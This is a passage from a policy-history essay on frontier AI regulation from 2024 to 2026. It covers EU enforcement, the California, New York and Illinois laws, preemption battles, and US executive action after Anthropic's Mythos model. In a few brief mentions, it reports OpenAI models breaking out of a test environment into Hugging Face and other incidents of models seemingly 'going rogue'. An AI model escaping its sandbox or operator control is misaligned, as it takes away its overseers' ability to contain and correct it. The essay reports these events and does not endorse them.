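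The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and order companies to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also fine them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights, according to *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026). The inclusion of loss of control suggests that consumer and civil rights groups were not the only ones who shaped the rules.

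So far the Act's rules for general-purpose models have held up better than its older part. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the centre of the Commission's original proposal, to December 2027 and August 2028. It enforced the rules for general-purpose models on time, although lawmakers had added them late and in a hurry. One reason may be that the largest developers had already signed a code and knew what was expected. Another is that the rules are in a binding regulation, which no government or new Commission can revoke alone, whereas a new president could revoke Biden's order alone.

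Enforcement has begun cautiously. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the EU could recall models in extreme cases.

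The AI Office employs more than 125 people, but only 36 worked in the unit that evaluates models when the office's powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In July, two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and he urged the office to use its powers more actively, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

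## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2024 to 2026

While the EU was finishing its rules, Congress passed no law on frontier models, and legislators in a few large states tried to pass their own. California's legislature passed a strict bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. California and New York enacted milder laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
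|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | Signed, July 2026 |
| **Main legislators** | Scott Wiener | Scott Wiener | Alex Bores, Andrew Gounardes | Mary Edly-Allen, Daniel Didech |
| **Ban on releasing dangerous models** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Compulsory outside audits** | Yes | No | No | Yes, yearly |
| **Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

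### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published the outline of a frontier AI bill in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California an outside group can be a bill's official sponsor, which usually means it proposed the bill or helped write it. SB 1047's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth-led group Encode Justice (now Encode), and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly on incomes and corporate power. The evidence of advocates' drafting is therefore on the public record in California, whereas for Biden's order it came from a press investigation.

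The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Its first version would have made developers certify before release that a model lacked hazardous capabilities (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*). The version that reached the governor was still strict. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, have outside auditors check their compliance, and assess a model's safety before each release. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The penalty for causing serious harm would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence.

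SB 1047 was also the first serious test of whether the companies that had publicly warned about AI would support a binding law. Altman had asked the US Senate for licensing in May 2023, but OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Google and Meta. Anthropic obtained amendments and then gave it cautious support. Nancy Pelosi and several other members of Congress from California opposed it. The legislature passed it with broad support, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

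In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. This can't have been his whole reason, because a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and puts its main duties on even fewer companies. The more important difference between the bills is that SB 53 does not let the state stop a release. Baumgartner and colleagues found that in Washington the position of the president's administration mattered far more than lobbying money, and the veto suggests the same is true of governors.

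### From the veto to SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to study how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. None of the three came from the safety organisations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI among the many people thanked for comments on the draft, but this is weak evidence of influence.

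Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025. The first version contained only whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which he had carried over from SB 1047. The experts published their final report in June, recommending transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. In July Wiener added transparency duties to the bill based on the report. The official sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that works on AI safety laws.

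The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks, and publish a summary of their assessments with each new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

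The bill lost much of its force in its last weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that legislative staff wrote for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The most important were:

| | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest penalty** | $10 million | $1 million |
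| **Outside audits** | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| **Yearly revenue that makes a developer "large"** | $100 million | $500 million |
| **Who could update the definition of a covered developer** | The attorney general | The legislature, after advice from a state department |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Included contractors | Only employees who work on serious safety risks |
| **Assessments of models used internally** | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |

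For the smallest company subject to the full duties, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. Losing protection for contractors also matters, because companies often hire outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, and they are well placed to notice when a company ignores their findings.

Opponents had more influence on these final changes than the sponsors or the governor's experts. The experts had stressed independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. The final bill requires no audits, and its revenue threshold is five times the previous one.

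Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, the first major developer to do so. It wrote that the bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". By then the Assembly committee had approved a stronger version 10 to 0, so the endorsement does not explain why the bill existed, though it may have made it easier for Newsom to sign. After he signed it on 29 September, Meta called the law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased with the law's path towards harmonisation with federal rules. Neither had openly championed it, and two trade groups whose members included some of these companies had asked for a veto.

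Newsom convened his experts because he was vetoing SB 1047, a 2024 bill sponsored by safety groups, and SB 53 followed the experts' report. He credited them in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Read alone, that statement could suggest that California would have reached the law through its own expert process, but without the failed campaign for SB 1047 there would have been no veto and probably no report.

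### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originated with Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Bores, a computer scientist, worked in the technology industry before entering politics, so he needed less outside help than most legislators to understand the subject. New York has no equivalent of California's official outside sponsors, and the public record does not show who else worked on the text.

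New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred the release of some models. It also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These figures are 10% and 30% of $100 million, the training cost at which SB 1047 would have begun to apply. The match suggests that New York's drafters started from SB 1047, but both figures are round numbers, so it could be a coincidence.

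Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December only after securing amendments that brought it close to SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes. The amendments lowered the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. An earlier requirement for outside audits had also been dropped after fierce opposition. New York kept its own 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

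In both California and New York, the legislature was willing to pass a stronger law than the governor would accept. The companies and their trade groups therefore had two chances to weaken each bill, and the second time they had to persuade only the governor. SB 53 probably also made it easier for Hochul to sign RAISE, since she could point to a compromise that the state with the most AI companies had already accepted.

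### Illinois before and after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Illinois passed SB 315 the next month, so the announcement may have prompted the law.

SB 315 dates from January 2025, but according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*, it originally made only technical changes to a law on predatory loans. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Senator Mary Edly-Allen replaced that text with an AI bill on 11 May 2026. Using the January 2025 date would therefore place the bill long before Mythos, although its AI text was added afterwards.

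The actual predecessors of SB 315 were other bills from the start of 2026:

- On 29 January, Representative Daniel Didech filed the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026), which combined frontier safety with child protection and included outside audits.
- On 3 February, Edly-Allen filed a Senate version of it, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026).
- The same day she filed a separate frontier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026).
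- On 4 February, Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

Mythos therefore fails a hoop test as the origin of the Illinois law, because legislators had proposed safety frameworks, incident reports and audits more than two months before the announcement. They had taken much of this from California. SB 3312 also planned a public computing cluster called ILCompute, which was almost certainly based on California's CalCompute.

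Support grew after Mythos. SB 3312 had no co-sponsors until 10 April, and ten senators had joined by 14 May. But the Senate also held two long hearings on AI in April, which would have drawn senators' attention anyway, and Didech's bill had already gained its first co-sponsor in early February. According to Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, Edly-Allen explained the hurry by citing ChatGPT, which had reached 100 million users in two months.

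The companies' change of position explains the growth in support at least as well. In April, OpenAI was backing Cunningham's bill. Under the bill, developers would not be liable for incidents that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did over $1 billion in property damage, as long as they had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261. According to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026), the Secure AI Project said its polling found that 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The group had an interest in that result, but legal scholars also thought the bill required very little of developers, and one objected that developers would get near-total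 protection in return. Experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

By mid-May both companies had hired lobbyists in the state capital and supported SB 315. Edly-Allen dropped the stricter child-protection version because of what she called "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations. OpenAI welcomed the new bill as part of a "de facto nationwide approach" while Congress failed to act.

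The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later. Cunningham and John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, joined as chief co-sponsors. Curran had complained that the first draft set too few limits on who could act as an auditor, and amendments then specified who could carry out the audits. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reports that the amendments reflected requests from the state emergency agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

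If Anthropic's Mythos model influenced the Illinois law, it most likely did so by helping to keep the audit requirement. California and New York had both dropped audits in 2025, but Illinois kept them after Anthropic said Mythos was too powerful to release to the public. However, Anthropic was already backing a bill with audits before the final negotiations, and that support may have been enough to keep them. Emails from the talks in April and May could show whether anyone cited Mythos to defend the audit clause.

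### Why these three states

Legislators in all fifty states read the same news about AI, but only three states had frontier AI laws by July 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows the bills up to June 2026, finds similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Neither had failed, but Michigan's was not close to approval. SB 1047 is the clearest failure, so the comparison is mostly between the three states with laws and states where no similar bill got far enough to be defeated.

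The presence of a local AI industry explains little about why these states passed frontier AI laws. The California governor's office counts 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies in the state, and much of that industry fought SB 1047. Illinois has no leading frontier developer, yet it passed the strictest of the three laws. A large local industry makes legislators more aware of AI, but it also gives them more to lose from regulating it.

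Individual legislators mattered more in some states than in others. Wiener wrote both Californian bills, the second after a veto that would have discouraged many politicians. In Illinois, three legislators filed frontier bills within a week, so someone else could have pursued the issue if Edly-Allen had not. Michigan's bill has a Republican sponsor but is stuck, which shows that a willing legislator is not enough to pass a law.

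Party control and population best predict which states passed frontier AI laws. In 2025 Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in fifteen states, of which California, New York and Illinois are the most populous. If all fifteen had been equally likely to pass such a law, and had acted independently, there would have been a 1 in 455 chance that the three that did were the three largest.

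Large states have good reasons to go first, since a company can't easily give up customers in California or New York, and a law there affects what it does everywhere. Once a developer has published its safety framework for California, people in Oregon can read it too, so Oregon gains little by passing the same law. The small number of states with these laws is therefore weaker evidence of resistance elsewhere than it appears.

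Advocates have the same reasons to concentrate on large states, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of size. The Secure AI Project sponsored the California bill and testified for the Illinois one. Companies also preferred a few matching state laws. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of start-ups, objected to the Illinois audits because they broke a plan to have "three states all following the same framework". Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes the three laws as a set that was apparently coordinated intentionally. If so, they are closer to one political success than to three.

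### Do the laws only require what companies already did?

Critics can argue that advocates spent three years obtaining laws that require companies to keep doing what they already did. Much of the evidence for this comes from the laws' supporters. Anthropic told the Assembly that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor of the bill, wrote in a press release that it "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed and that the ones closest to industry practice became law.

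A common argument for making voluntary practices mandatory is that companies can otherwise abandon them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic argued in its letter that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety work and disclosure to compete. There had been signs of this. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing the model and its tests, about three weeks later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a model.

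This reply is only partly convincing, because SB 53 lets each company set its own level of safety in a framework it writes itself. The company may weaken that framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It would violate the law by breaking its promises or lying about keeping them, but not by openly promising less.

The laws add duties that companies had not generally accepted. California requires companies to report confidentially on models they use only internally, where a dangerous model may be in use long before the public hears of it. It also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, even if their employer has broken no law. Illinois goes further. Outside auditors will check each large developer's compliance every year, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditors' report.

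The objection also assumes that advocates did not influence the companies' practices. Anthropic wrote its first safety framework in 2023 with advice from ARC Evals, the testing non-profit, and other companies later adopted similar documents. Advocates may therefore have influenced the laws first through the companies and then through the legislatures. A comparison of the laws with industry practice in 2025 would not show the earlier influence.

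### What the states would have passed without advocates

These laws are better evidence of advocates' influence than Britain's AI Safety Institute or Biden's executive order. Sunak and Biden wanted to act on AI and could do so on their own. No governor asked for a frontier AI law before legislators sent one, and safety groups officially sponsored both California bills.

Without the advocates from 2023 onward, California would probably have had no frontier AI law by the end of 2025. Wiener might still have taken up the subject, since many worried AI researchers live and work in his district. But he would have needed someone else to do much of the drafting and organise supporters, and the unions and children's groups that supported SB 53 usually have more pressing demands than reports on catastrophic risk. The legislature would very likely have passed other AI laws instead, such as ones on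 fake videos and chatbots for children.

Anthropic is the most plausible substitute for the advocates. In July 2025 it published a proposal for a transparency law and recommended it to federal and state legislators. The proposal might have found a sponsor in a large state by 2027, so advocates probably sped up the passage of some kind of law by a year or two. Anthropic's proposal was less demanding than SB 53 and, as CSIS notes, lacked security measures such as protection of model weights.

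No particular event explains the timing of the bills. Wiener introduced SB 1047 fifteen months after ChatGPT's release, and SB 53 followed California's legislative calendar. ChatGPT contributed importantly by making the subject respectable enough for a large majority to vote for SB 1047, but it also made the subject respectable in states that passed no frontier AI laws.

Advocates had less control over the content of the laws. They obtained a legal definition of catastrophic risk that includes loss of control, and they kept the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order after Trump revoked it. They lost the ban on dangerous releases, the audits in California and New York, and nearly all the financial penalties.

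In Illinois the advocates' direct contribution is harder to find. By 2026 two large developers wanted a third state to pass a matching law, several legislators had bills ready, and California had supplied the text. Illinois might well have passed a frontier AI law even if the Secure AI Project had not been involved, though perhaps without requiring audits. Advocates influenced Illinois mostly indirectly, to the extent that they had shaped California's law.

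### Who stopped federal preemption

The main threat to these measures was preemption, federal action that blocks or overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. If the moratorium had become law, California could have passed SB 53 but not enforced it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

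That margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition, because the result was in doubt until the previous day. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, on a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and artists. She then withdrew from the deal, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. Without her, the moratorium lacked the votes to survive, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

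Encode says it was "instrumental in rallying opposition" to the moratorium. It organised five open letters in six weeks, which it says represented more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. The letters show that Encode was active, but the claim that it was decisive is its own. State officials had more obvious influence over wavering Republicans. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote against the moratorium in May, as did seventeen Republican governors in late June. They were defending their own authority, as well as laws on fraud, privacy and child abuse that had nothing to do with frontier models.

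Blackburn's reasons also suggest that the safety groups were not decisive. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had worked for years on children's safety online. Without the safety groups, she would have had the same objections, the governors and attorneys general would have written much the same letters, and the moratorium would probably still have failed. Encode's appeal to parents suggests that it understood which argument was more likely to persuade Republican senators.

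Supporters of preemption tried and failed again in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. In December, Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal money from them. The order could not repeal state laws, and it did not deter Hochul, who signed RAISE about a week later, or Governor JB Pritzker, who signed SB 315 the following July.

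Conservatives remained divided. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) disputed the White House's case for overriding the states. The institute works on marriage and family life, so its opposition is hard to attribute to the funders of AI safety.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Safety groups were again one part of an opposing coalition.

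The draft would have overridden state laws but kept much of their content as national rules. Its rules for frontier developers closely followed the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and it would have required audits of the leading companies twice a year.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which drew on a Reuters report. It too would override state AI laws, but it would also legally require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care) and let the federal government block unsafe models. None of the three state laws goes that far. SB 1047 was the last bill with a comparable ban to reach California's governor.

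## The federal reversal of 2025 and the return of model testing in 2026

In January 2025 a new president took office and cancelled the existing federal rules on frontier models, turning federal policy against the advocates. The same government took up model testing in earnest in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and in September senators discussed a federal power to block unsafe models. Advocates stayed active throughout, so these years are a rough test of how much policy depended on them.

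### What Trump removed and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. AI companies no longer had to tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs, their security or their test results. Three days later Trump signed his own order. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes it as an instruction to senior officials to end every measure the Biden administration had adopted to regulate advanced models.

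Safety advocates probably did not provoke the revocation of Biden's AI order. Trump cancelled nearly 80 of Biden's orders and memoranda in the same document. Republicans had already promised to repeal the AI order in their July 2024 platform, saying it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. An AI order that covered only civil rights and jobs would have been at least as likely to be revoked.

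In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that he also suspected AI companies of asking for rules to crush future competitors. The American safety institute took no part in the summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

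Axios reported in late May 2025 that the institute would soon get a new name that still included "safety", and would keep largely the same duties. Within a week, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), without "safety" in its name, and said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would still write guidance and test models, with more attention to the models' commercial potential. According to NIST, Trump's AI Action Plan gave the centre new work with American developers in July.

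The Trump administration ended the compulsory reporting and kept the voluntary testing. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie attributes the survival of the institute's core mission to support from both parties, industry and the public. He wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had lobbied for the institute, so he had an interest in that explanation. But he is probably right about industry. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits had asked Congress to give the institute a basis in law. The companies preferred one federal testing body to many state ones, and they would have preferred it even without any advocates.

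### Whether early advocacy backfired

Seven weeks before the revocation, Anton Leicht foresaw part of this when he argued that two years of advocacy had gained little and had created an organised opposition. He cited the fight over SB 1047 and also the warnings about AI-made pathogens that advocates had used to get officials' attention. Some officials came away expecting the danger sooner than the facts justified, and those advocates lost credibility when later evidence suggested that current models added little biological risk. Rules against future dangers are also hard to win support for, because companies face the paperwork immediately and nobody's life visibly improves.

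Leicht made an exception for the safety institutes. They had met little resistance when governments founded them, had won respect for their expertise, and could speak with authority when the next policy window opened. He thought advocates might have done better by using the first window to build, fund and protect them.

The record since then supports Leicht on the institutes. Biden's order was revoked, but the American institute kept most of its work and its British counterpart grew. His argument looks weaker on regulation, since California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI and the EU has begun enforcing its rules. However, he was doubting the prospect of comprehensive legislation by 2028, and none of the three state laws is comprehensive. They do show that the coalition against SB 1047 could weaken later bills but not stop them.

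He was right that the opposition would organise. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict AI rules. In the White House, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused a "doomer industrial complex" of spreading fear to capture the regulators. Sacks probably would not have used that phrase without the advocates, but the administration might still have adopted the same policy, because he was a venture capitalist who distrusted regulation in general.

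The backlash argument is hard to settle because there is no case in which the danger became visible before advocates had spoken. But Leicht also said that advocates should have waited to act until the risks had become tangible, and one of those risks became tangible sixteen months after he wrote.

### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave about 50 companies access first so they could repair their own systems.

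Britain's AI Security Institute also had early access. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of contests in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model had completed an expert-level contest before April 2025, and Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

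The institute cautioned that its test could not show whether Mythos would get into a well-guarded system, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute also described Mythos as a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

These results were public by 14 April, when the programmer Simon Willison discussed them in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026). He took them as independent support for Anthropic's account, which mattered because Anthropic was also advertising its product by calling it too dangerous to sell.

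The National Security Agency (NSA) began using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and the White House objected when Anthropic proposed expanding access from about 50 companies to 120. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement alarmed people in both Washington and Silicon Valley.

### From the first review plan to a signed order

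In early May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing new models before release. Officials had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The same week the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements with the institute in August 2024, under Biden.

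The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May. It cancelled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their flights. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post, had telephoned Trump that morning without telling other officials. Sacks told him that people in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. One person familiar with the decision dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted".

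The draft was mild. Most of it dealt with the government's own computer security. Developers could choose to show the government a powerful model up to 90 days early, and the text expressly ruled out compulsory licences.

The companies then helped to revive the order. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies had joined Sacks in warning that 90 days was too long. But executives at several of the largest firms told officials that the White House could not put off an order forever, because their models would only get more powerful. The article also describes a weekend of redrafting and a meeting on Monday 1 June that included Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Newsday noted that Trump signed the order the next day without a ceremony.

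Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text of the order nearly identical to a leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), notes two notable differences: the 90-day period had been cut to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and agencies now had to consult the commerce secretary.

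| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies' part** | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| **What the government receives** | Reports on training, security and the company's own tests | Access to the model itself, for up to 30 days |
| **Models covered** | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability |
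| **Who decides which models are covered** | The Commerce Department | The director of the NSA |
| **Dangers considered** | Weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control | Cyberattacks |

Trump's new order only partly resembles the requirement he had revoked, though PPC Land (2026) describes it as closely mirroring that requirement. Biden's order required reports but did not give the government access to the models, and his administration obtained that access only through voluntary agreements. Trump's order imposes no requirements.

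Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. Many news reports said instead that the 30 days come before the model's public release. An analysis in Just Security points out that nothing limits how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model. A company that joined the scheme could therefore have its public launch delayed by much more than a month.

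### The restriction of 12 June

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, traces the decision to concerns that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, raised with the White House. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that the risk was no greater than with other models already on sale.

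On 26 June the government let a group of trusted American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restriction. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious use. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) describes this as strong-arming and as the start of an informal licensing system.

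OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in June, reportedly at the government's request (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). By the end of the month, executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were asking for formal rules. They called the improvised controls more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report cited in Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026).

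The government finished its voluntary framework in early August. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent edits to a draft. The companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August accepted the final version, but the administration did not plan to publish it. By then officials were worried about more than Mythos. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) links the meeting to a series of incidents in which advanced models had seemingly gone rogue.

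### The task force and the third name

Trump's own remarks in the autumn were mixed. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. About two weeks later he hosted the heads of the AI companies and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. On 4 October he set up the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) attributes the name to Trump's attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". Vance and Bessent are members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

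In early November Trump told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails if they left America ahead of China. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

The testing centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified testing of models and concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also responsible for defending American technology against foreign regulation it considers burdensome. Outside groups have adapted to the new vocabulary. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, renamed its AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy" in November, according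 to Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*.

The word "safety" remained unwelcome even as model testing returned. In May 2026, seven weeks after the Mythos announcement, NIST dropped the word from the name of the group of outside organisations that advises on AI measurement, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

### Whether anyone cared before Mythos

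Rinehart once told someone from the national security world that he had worked on AI policy for nearly ten years. The person laughed and said, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Rinehart disliked the remark but thought it was fundamentally true.

The claim is false if applied to everyone. By April 2026, two states had frontier AI laws, the EU had its rules, and Britain had been testing models for more than two years. The claim is more plausible for the Trump administration alone, but there is evidence against that too.

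Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* describes a framework that would have the Pentagon test AI before any level of government used it. One of the article's two sources said the framework was already being worked on before Mythos. If so, Mythos fails a hoop test as the origin of that framework. But testing what the government buys is ordinary caution by a customer, and a much smaller step than reviewing models before companies release them to anyone. No official has said that the administration was planning such a review before April.

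In February 2026, the *New York Times* quoted Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an advocacy group, as saying that "the political winds have shifted in our direction", a remark Klare repeats. He attributed the shift mostly to models becoming more capable. He said this two months before the announcement, so hindsight cannot have influenced him, though advocates often have reason to sound as if they are winning.

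However, Axios reported in April that Trump officials were still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency, which suggests that the administration had not yet changed its mind.

Axios notes that many of the options under discussion in May already existed in Biden's order. Trump's officials had a recent American example of how to involve the government before a release, and a centre that had working agreements with two developers. Mythos gave them a reason to use what they had inherited. Hardly anyone at the top of the administration had cared before then, but people lower down had carried on testing anyway.

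### Other reasons for the change

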